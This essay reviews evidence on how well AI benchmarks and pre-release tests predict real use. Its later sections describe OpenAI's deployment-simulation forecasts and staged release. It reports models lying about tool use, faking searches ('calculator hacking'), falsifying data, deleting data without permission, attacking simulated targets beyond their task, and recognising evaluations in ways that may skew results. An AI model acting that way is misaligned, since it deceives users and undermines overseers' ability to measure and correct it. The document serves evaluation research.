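The person operating a system can change the result in many cases. Weapons testers see this when ordinary soldiers replace expert crews. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for the language models GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Doctors wrote ten descriptions of someone with symptoms, such as a sudden severe headache. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in the UK and randomly assigned them to use one of the models or any other source they liked, usually a search engine. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

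When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming conditions.

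The transcripts help show where the loss occurred. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, partly because users had left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, users gave incomplete information at the start of 16 and added more later in only 7 of those. Users then often left the right suggestion out of their answer. The models had suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and users chose among them hardly better than chance.

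The scoring method may explain some of the drop. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so they had fewer chances to match than a model that listed several. But people using GPT-4o or Command R+ also did worse than the models alone at choosing what to do, where only one answer was allowed.

Bean and colleagues also scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, to check whether tests that are easier to run would have predicted these results. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario, and the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated.

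The researchers then replaced the human participants with another language model that played the patient. These simulated users named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real ones. Their results also varied too little, since they usually got a scenario right in all ten trials or wrong in all ten. For the course of action, a 10-point rise in simulated scores went with a rise of only 2 to 3 points in human scores, depending on the model. For naming conditions, simulated and human scores were unrelated.

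The study's participants were healthy people reading a description, so they may have been calmer than someone in pain, or tried less hard. The data are from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice. Bean and colleagues expected them to score higher on medical benchmarks but did not know whether users would benefit. Higher scores on a benchmark that failed to predict the results for these three models would not show whether they do.

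### Novices in the laboratory

Two trials from 2026 show that the benefit of AI help can depend on the kind of task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, people without training answered biology questions and did related work on a computer. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly quadrupling the odds of a correct answer.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an eight-week trial of physical laboratory work that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the language models available in mid-2025 or only the internet. Of those with AI help, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. A later analysis that pooled the individual tasks estimated that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

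The main comparison was between four people and five, so the trial would probably not have detected a benefit even if AI had doubled the completion rate. The result is still evidence against the very large effect that the computer tasks might suggest. Laboratory work needs manual skill and careful repetition, which a correct written answer doesn't provide. Models released since mid-2025 may be better at helping people through such problems, but only another laboratory trial would show by how much.

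### Experienced programmers at work

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 programmers who had an average of five years' experience on their software projects. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

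In one study, programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The best models of the time could solve about half the problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, which would also have suggested a benefit.

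The estimate of the slowdown was imprecise, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer for the other ten. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards, and a model could not easily learn much of this from a short request. The programmers already knew the code, which left less for AI to add, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The result might therefore have been different with other tasks or users.

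Other trials did find a benefit. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined experiments on 4,867 programmers at three companies, some of whom received an early tool that suggested code as they typed. Those with access completed 26% more tasks (confidence interval about 6% to 46%). These programmers were not all experts on one mature project. The experiments also used a different outcome, the number of tasks completed, which can rise if people divide the same work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues fixed the tasks in advance to avoid this problem.

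The effect of experience is also mixed. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes an analysis of more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers. Less experienced programmers used AI more, but experienced ones made the productivity gains. General experience may help someone spot a bad suggestion, whereas long experience of one project mostly makes them faster without AI.

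METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the 10 programmers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for 47 new ones. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more time for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

METR considers both estimates unreliable, mainly because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Suppose AI cuts the time needed by 5% on 60% of tasks and by half on the other 40%, and all the tasks take equally long without it. The true saving is 23%, but if programmers hold back every task in the second group, the trial will show 5%, however many programmers take part.

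The problem may have affected the first trial as well. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant described holding back important or daunting tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. The participant also found later models so much better that a slowdown had become hard to believe. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to help a lot. This difference is consistent with the missing tasks being those where AI would have helped most.

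A newer design avoids asking anyone to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants had eight hours to make the same program run faster. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or the later Fable 5, both made by Anthropic. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This is good evidence of progress between the two models on that task, but the pilot didn't measure the benefit over having no AI, and one task cannot represent a programmer's whole job.

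Asking people how much AI helps them is much cheaper than running a trial, but less reliable. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. The gap may arise because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as making an attractive display of their data. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value.

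Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Over the past year, the company's models had improved on its index of benchmarks about 1.9 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, which assessed the company, treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one employee's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

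### From more code to more software

Even when a tool speeds up one task, much of the gain can be lost before the work is finished. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 programmers as they adopted tools such as GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex, and compared each with a similarly active programmer from a year earlier. Programmers who had adopted all three kinds of tool, from automatic completion to agents that work alone, saved 180% more changes to their code. But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install.

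Programmers choose when to adopt a tool, and some may do so just as they become busier. Demirer and colleagues found no sign of this before adoption and, as a check, ran the same analysis on tools without AI. Any remaining bias could explain the difference between code and releases only if it affected code much more.

Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and publish the code. METR (2026) uses a formula from economics to calculate how far faster coding raises a researcher's total output:

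increase in output = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here β is the share of time that the researcher spent on coding before AI, g is the speed-up in coding, and σ describes how easily more code can make up for less of everything else. When σ is zero, the two must stay in fixed proportion. For someone who spent half their time coding, the formula gives these results:

| Speed-up in coding | σ near 0 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 2 |
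|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.5 times | 1.6 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 5.5 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 2.5 times | Unlimited |

METR does not know the right value for AI research, so it tries a range. Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 for a related quantity, how easily more output from one stage of software production can replace human effort at the next. At that value, the gains in output from improving a model's coding score would shrink rapidly unless the model also took over some of the other work.

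More releases do not necessarily lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new applications rose after mid-2025 in three of four large online marketplaces and changed little in the fourth. Total use of new applications in their first three months did not increase in any of the four. The new applications may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves, where the benefit could be larger.

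### Measuring predictive validity

To establish predictive validity directly, researchers need scores and real outcomes for many models or many tasks, and preferably a forecast recorded before they saw the outcomes. Few studies come close to meeting these requirements. METR's code review, for example, covered five models. If the correlation between benchmark score and acceptance rate across five models were 0.8, the 95% interval for the true correlation would run from about −0.3 to 0.99, a range that includes both no correlation and a nearly perfect one. With 30 models, the interval would run from 0.62 to 0.90, but few organisations could afford to pay experts to review the work of that many models.

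The models also have to differ enough. If r is the correlation across all models, and the scores in a narrower group vary only u times as much, the correlation within that group is

r × u ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

provided that the relation is a straight line with the same scatter throughout. With r = 0.8 and u = 0.3, the result is 0.37. A benchmark that clearly distinguishes this year's models from last year's may therefore be a poor guide to choosing between this year's two best. The problem grows as models approach the top of existing tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

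A randomised trial shows only what a model did for one group of people on one set of tasks. This gives a single data point for judging a benchmark, but it does not rely on anyone's opinion of the benefit. Researchers learn more if they also change one part of the test at a time. Bean and colleagues could trace much of the medical failure to the users because they also had results for the same models and scenarios without users. Becker and colleagues had no such comparison for the programmers, so they had to infer the causes from recordings and interviews.

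Trials are slow compared with the release of new models. Bean and colleagues published their results 16 months after they finished collecting data. A buyer who can't wait can start from the gap measured for earlier models, as Army analysts do with earlier vehicles. If a new model scores 80% on SWE-bench Verified, subtracting METR's average gap of 24 points gives a forecast that maintainers will accept 56% of its patches, relative to human patches. The buyer should allow a wide range around that figure, because the gap was about 18 points for one project and 23 for another, and newer models may write tidier code. The buyer should also have maintainers review a sample of the new model's patches.

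## Forecasting how often an AI model will misbehave after release

A developer has to forecast how often its model will misbehave, as well as how much useful work it will do. A chatbot may write abusive text, give dangerous advice, or tell users it has finished work it never did. Many of these faults are uncommon but not extremely rare. A fault in 50 of every 100,000 replies would appear half a million times a day in a service that sends a billion replies daily.

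Developers often look for such faults with prompts that earlier models handled badly. As with other adversarial tests, the resulting failure rate predicts poorly how often the model will fail in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, gives the failure rates both on such prompts and in ordinary use for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026.

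| Type of disallowed content | Failures on hard prompts | Failures in use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 0.014% | about 1,200 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.063% | about 330 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.110% | about 60 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 0% | 0.011% | 0 |

The ratio varies too much for a developer to correct for it. For non-violent crime, the hard prompts produced no failures, although ordinary use did.

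Hard prompts can also give a misleading comparison between two models. They come from the failures of older models, so they may leave out requests that only the new model handles badly. They may also exaggerate a real weakness that users seldom encounter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update to that model's system card, reports that 9.9% of the model's replies in adversarial conversations about self-harm were bad, up from 3.3% for the previous model. OpenAI saw no such increase in its online experiments and planned to investigate the difference.

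The grading can also be wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) shows the apparent failure rate on hateful content rising from 5.7% to 13.2% between two models. OpenAI traced this result to requests for translations of hateful text, which its rules allow.

### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation, the replay method mentioned earlier, starts from what users actually asked. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

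1. Engineers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in a set-up as close as possible to the live service.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of fault.
4. The researchers add any important new fault to their list and fix the instructions that another AI model will use to grade replies. The share of replies with each fault becomes the forecast.
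5. After release, the researchers apply the same grading instructions to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The grading instructions need to be settled before release because a change in grading could create or hide a difference between the forecast and the outcome. The audit is meant to catch faults that nobody had set out to measure, such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

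Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations covered four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), which allowed three forecasts, each from one release to the next. The researchers tracked 20 faults, of which 11 were kinds of disallowed content and most of the others were ways of misleading the user, such as inventing the result of a web search.

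The data left out business accounts, software that connects to the models directly, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. The forecasts therefore apply to only part of the models' use.

### How good the forecasts were

This table shows six of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, as faults per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
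|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's clearest success was its forecast for lying about tools. The rate of such lies tripled between the two releases, and a developer who had assumed no change would have missed the increase. The method forecast a large fall in the rate of fabricated facts, but that rate rose.

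Williams and colleagues first checked whether the forecasts correctly predicted if a rate would rise or fall. They compared the simulation with OpenAI's hard prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content. Over the three releases, the rates for this content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Across all 20 faults, the simulation predicted the right direction for 84% of changes this large.

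The comparison of 92% with 54% depends on very few cases. Three of the hard prompts' six errors were for extremism, where no model failed on any prompt, so the test could not predict a direction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 cases out of 10 and the hard prompts in 7. That still favours the simulation, but a difference of two cases could easily be due to chance.

Across the three releases, forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

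However, a correlation across different faults can be high just because common faults usually stay common. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that simply repeats GPT-5.2's rates. Both have a median error of a factor of about 1.5.

Williams and colleagues made this comparison formally with a score for each fault:

score = −[q × ln p + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

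Here p is the forecast rate and q the observed one. The score is lowest when they are equal, and it penalises a forecast heavily if the fault is much more common than predicted. The simulation scored better for 11 of 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation 66% of the time. The study therefore gives no evidence that simulation was better overall than assuming the last release's rates.

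The average depended largely on three of the 20 faults. The simulation did much worse on fabricated facts and calculator hacking and much better on lying about tools, while its gains and losses on the other 17 nearly cancelled out. Another release could therefore easily produce a different result.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better for faults whose rates changed more. It had a smaller error than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. This grouping favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor for every fault in the group of 11. A developer also can't tell before release which faults will be in that group.

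The timing of the forecasts weakens the evidence further. The researchers registered their predictions in March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods.

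| Version of the forecasts | p-value against last release's rates | p-value against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Failure rates on hard prompts are very different from those in use, so the researchers had to convert them before making the comparison. For each type of content, they fitted a line through the results for three earlier models and used it to estimate GPT-5.4's rate in use from its hard-prompt result. Three points are very few for such a line. Williams and colleagues say the final p-value of 0.047, which appears to favor the simulation modestly, should not count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts made before the release did not clearly beat either rival.

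### Finding faults that nobody expected

The audit for new faults has the less demanding aim of detecting that a fault exists. In the period they studied, Williams and colleagues found one important new fault, calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The audit found this fault when they later applied it to a simulation of GPT-5.1, so it would have warned OpenAI before release.

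For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new type of misleading conduct would occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. They assumed that their audit would find any fault that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. A fault with a rate of 1 in 35,000 would appear about 20 times on average and have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit of real conversations found no new type of misleading conduct.

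That result depends on the audit being as sensitive as assumed, and the evidence for that sensitivity comes from one fairly common fault. The audit might miss a subtler fault even if it appeared 50 times.

### The largest miss

The worst forecast was also for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. In 200,000 replies, that is about 70 cases instead of three or four, a difference too large to be due to chance. The forecast implied that the fault would almost disappear, but its rate tripled.

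To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again on openings from its own conversations after release. This let them divide the error into two parts:

total error = usage error × condition error

The usage error is the difference between the results of replaying GPT-5.2's conversations and the results of replaying GPT-5.4's own. The condition error is the difference between the results of replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations and the results from the live service.

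If the reproduction had been perfect, the largest error for any fault would have been about 2.5-fold. Changed conversations can therefore account for a factor of at most 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, which leaves a condition error of at least 8-fold.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they ran the model on different software from the live service, and have since corrected the mismatch. Calculator hacking may have been affected most because it depends on the browser tool, though they did not test this explanation. If they are right, that is good news for the method, since engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

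A developer can also correct for part of the condition error without knowing its cause. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.2's own conversations with GPT-5.2, they got 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000, although the real rate was 56.0. Their forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 was probably too low for the same reason. Applying the simulated change to the real rate gives

56.0 × (36.5 ÷ 37.6) = 54.4

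which is much closer to the observed 63.4. For the nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures, this correction reduces the median error from about 1.5 times to about 1.25, though nobody recorded the corrected forecasts in advance. As with two wings in one wind tunnel, it works only if the simulation is wrong by a similar factor for both models.

The rate of a typical fault also varied more from week to week within a single release than from one release to the next. Some of the weekly variation may come from updates that OpenAI made to the models' instructions after release. Williams and colleagues had drawn conversation openings from a long period to get a broad sample, but concluded that the most recent conversations would probably have been better.

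### Simulating the tools a model uses

Many models now work as agents, which run programs, edit files and send requests to other computers. One coding task can involve hundreds of actions. Replaying the task with an unreleased model is difficult because the files have changed since the original conversation. It can also be dangerous, because a model with access to live systems might cause the damage that the test is meant to forecast.

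OpenAI's solution is to have another language model imitate the tools. When the model under test asks to open a file or run a command, the imitator writes a plausible response. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff and gave the imitator four aids:

- the original conversation, so that it could return the same response to the same request
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands safely
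- a database of past requests and responses
- access to online services that let it read but not change anything

They then showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of each task and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, almost the 50% that guessing would give.

A judge's failure to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists, particularly here, because GPT-5.4 was both imitator and judge and the researchers had adjusted the instructions for both roles over eight rounds. It is more useful to check whether simulated and real tasks produce the same faults, and for GPT-5.4 the rates were similar. The original conversation probably helped a great deal in that check. It helps less when a new model takes a different route through the task, which is when the developer most needs the forecast.

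OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a partial test on a newer model. In simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol more often took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without permission, than its predecessor did. OpenAI saw increases of a similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the model. This is encouraging, but OpenAI did not publish the two sets of rates side by side, and some of the simulated tasks used openings taken from staff use of an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

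OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two models on 54,218 replayed coding tasks. A grader flagged 73 serious actions by GPT-5.6 Sol and 34 by GPT-6 Astra, a reduction of 53%. Allowing for chance, the reduction is probably between 30% and 69%, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the whole difference. OpenAI treats the result as evidence only about use by its own staff, because its customers' tasks are different.

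### Forecasts from public conversations

The method needs private conversations that only the developer has. To see whether outsiders could do something similar, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without their names.

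Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a fault 63.9% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Outsiders face another problem when conduct depends on the model's intentions, because they usually cannot see its written reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

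*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the analysis with five models. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a fault that affects 1 reply in 1,000 from one that affects 1 in 100,000, but not to detect a doubling of the rate.

The average error was about 37 times as large for faults involving tools and long tasks as for other faults. About two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. Even so, replaying the sample with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, so replaying old conversations can sometimes reveal a new model's faults.

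Researchers can also use a public collection of conversations to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had an OpenAI model judge the replies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for serious misconduct, the two rankings were almost the same. This is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios rather than real conversations. Sheahan and Carroll could not tell whether both tests measure a real tendency towards misconduct or mostly reflect ordinary quality, such as how well a model follows instructions. They also accept that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models.

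### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test, is a further reason to use real conversations. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it takes the situation for real, and in 0.1% when it recognises a test. The measured rate is then

rate = share recognised × 0.1% + share not recognised × 1%

If the model recognises 99% of the test cases as tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.11%. If it also mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the rate in use is 0.96%, almost nine times higher. This gap is a condition error, so more test cases would not remove it.

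Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different tests were by asking GPT-5.2 whether complete transcripts came from a test or from real use. Across six groups of ordinary tests, it classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The model seemed to rely largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

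A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the researchers also looked for such thoughts in its written reasoning. Reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of replayed ones, but ranged from 0.8% to 76% in the ordinary tests. The replay was also much closer to real use by this measure.

None of these figures shows how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. Two outside organisations encountered that problem when they tested GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI published their findings in its system card. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of an evaluation in 41% of samples, and in 51%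 at the highest reasoning setting. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

The UK's AI Security Institute found serious misconduct when it gave Astra hard cybersecurity problems in a simulated environment. The model attacked simulated targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Astra's reasoning often included discussion of whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it.

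If the model attacked only because it knew that no real system was involved, the test overstates the danger. The institute did not know whether this was the case and was running further experiments. It noted that in earlier real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their tasks. A model's awareness that it is being tested can therefore bias the result in either direction, so testers cannot assume that the true rate is always higher.

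Replay may also be losing some of its advantage. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is sensible, but it misses any awareness that a model doesn't express in its written reasoning. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the later GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

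Car emissions tests have had a similar problem. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognised when a car was being tested. Regulators ran the test in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and reduced their effect on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million diesel cars worldwide had the software.

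Repeating the laboratory test would only have produced the same false result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring cars' emissions on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit, while a car from another manufacturer mostly stayed within it.

From September 2017 the European Union required new types of car to pass an emissions test on public roads as well as one in the laboratory. It had begun preparing the road test before the Volkswagen scandal, because diesel cars from many manufacturers emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. The laboratory test was still useful for comparing cars under identical conditions, and the road test showed how far its results applied in ordinary driving.

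The comparison with AI has limits. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to pass the test, whereas a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. An inspector can also drive a car on a real road before it goes on sale. The nearest equivalent for an unreleased model is to replay real conversations. This is a careful reconstruction of real use, and measurements after release are still necessary to check its accuracy.

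### What replay leaves out

Users had no reason to ask the previous model for things it could not do, so few openings from past conversations will contain requests for a new model's added abilities. New tools, world events and changes in season can also alter what people ask. A developer can give more weight to a kind of request that has become more common, but only if it appears in the openings. The three forecasts that Williams and colleagues tested were between fairly similar models, so they are weak evidence about a release that changes what a model can do.

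OpenAI also does not expect its experiments to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, even 200,000 replies without a failure would be consistent with a rate as high as 1.5 per 100,000. The methods described earlier for searching for rare failures or extrapolating to them may help, but they also need examples of the right kind of prompt.

Replay also tests only one new reply. In a long conversation, the earlier replies come from the old model, and the user's messages respond to those replies. If the new model would have handled the start of the conversation differently, the user might never have asked the question in the replay. Williams and colleagues report that generating several new replies did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. That is reassuring for faults that appear in a single reply, but less reassuring for harm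 that builds up over weeks, such as a user's growing emotional dependence on a chatbot.

The forecast also depends on the grader's accuracy. Several of the tracked faults depend on what the model intended, which the grader judges from the model's written reasoning. If future models write down less of their reasoning, these faults could become harder to detect in both the simulation and real use. The forecast would then match the rate measured after release, but both would be too low.

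### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Forecasting a rate is appealing mainly because anyone who later sees the outcome can check the forecast. OpenAI has published several forecasts since GPT-5.4, but its system cards do not yet provide a public record of how accurate those forecasts were.

In April 2026, OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 and said the method was experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By July, it had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's actual rates of misbehavior. OpenAI said it would prioritize such comparisons in future system cards. The August update for GPT-5.6 reported results on hard prompts but no forecasts from simulation. In September, the card for GPT-6 Astra included the simulated coding tasks, but its sections on disallowed content and coding conduct did not compare earlier forecasts with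 outcomes.

Readers cannot use the published forecasts to compare models. OpenAI forecast 56 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it found no significant difference in harassment when it simulated both models with the same software. Most of the apparent sixfold improvement must therefore come from changes in the measurement.

In one useful check in the July card, OpenAI replayed the openings of GPT-5.5's own conversations through the same model and compared the results with the real rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misleading conduct. This check measures the condition error but not the usage error, because the openings came from the same period as the real rates.

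OpenAI also used those simulations to forecast changes from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. It expected 40% more disallowed sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and about 40% fewer bad replies on mental health. It identified these changes with a statistical test that gives a false alarm up to 10% of the time, without adjusting for testing many faults at once. If it tested ten faults and none had really changed, about one would still appear to have changed. The simulations also found no calculator hacking. That result deserves some caution, given the forecast for the same fault in GPT-5.4.

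A developer can reasonably improve its simulation between releases, and should not keep a known error just to make results comparable. It can still keep a comparable record by running the old graders and software alongside the new ones for one release. It would then use the old version to test the last forecast fairly and the new version to make the next one.

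## Releasing an AI model in stages

In a staged release, a developer offers a new model to a growing set of users, or for a growing set of tasks, and decides at each step whether to continue. By starting with a few users, the developer can check a forecast of the model's performance before everyone depends on it. Flight testers do something similar when they raise an aircraft's speed a little at a time.

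A typical release has four steps. The stopping rules in this table are only examples.

| Step | What the developer measures | Example of a stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Harmful or unauthorised actions during staff's own work | Pause after one serious action that the user did not ask for |
| Selected outside users | Faults on unfamiliar tasks, and ways past the safeguards | Pause if a tester obtains dangerous help that other tools don't give |
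| A small random share of traffic | Fault rates compared with the current model's | Pause if a serious fault is clearly more common |
| General release | Rare faults, slow effects and organised misuse | Restore the old model if harm grows faster than engineers can fix it |

The developer should write each rule down before the step begins, because a bad result is easy to explain away once people are using a model and like it.

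No early group of users fully represents the people who will use a model after general release. An AI company's staff do far more programming than the public, and selected customers usually want the trial to go well. Testing the model on a random share of traffic removes most of the error caused by such differences in use. But attackers can't count on reaching a model that answers one conversation in a hundred, so they may not seriously try to attack it until general release.

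### What 1% of the traffic can reveal

Suppose a service handles 50 million conversations a day and gives the new model 1% of them, or 500,000. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, the developer can expect five cases a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is 1 − e⁻⁵, or about 99%.

Someone still has to recognise a failure when it occurs. If a failure occurs an average of five times a day and automated monitoring detects one case in five, the developer will see an average of one a day and has a 63% chance of seeing at least one on the first day. If the developer relies on complaints and only one affected user in 50 complains, it will have to wait 30 days for a 95% chance of receiving at least one complaint.

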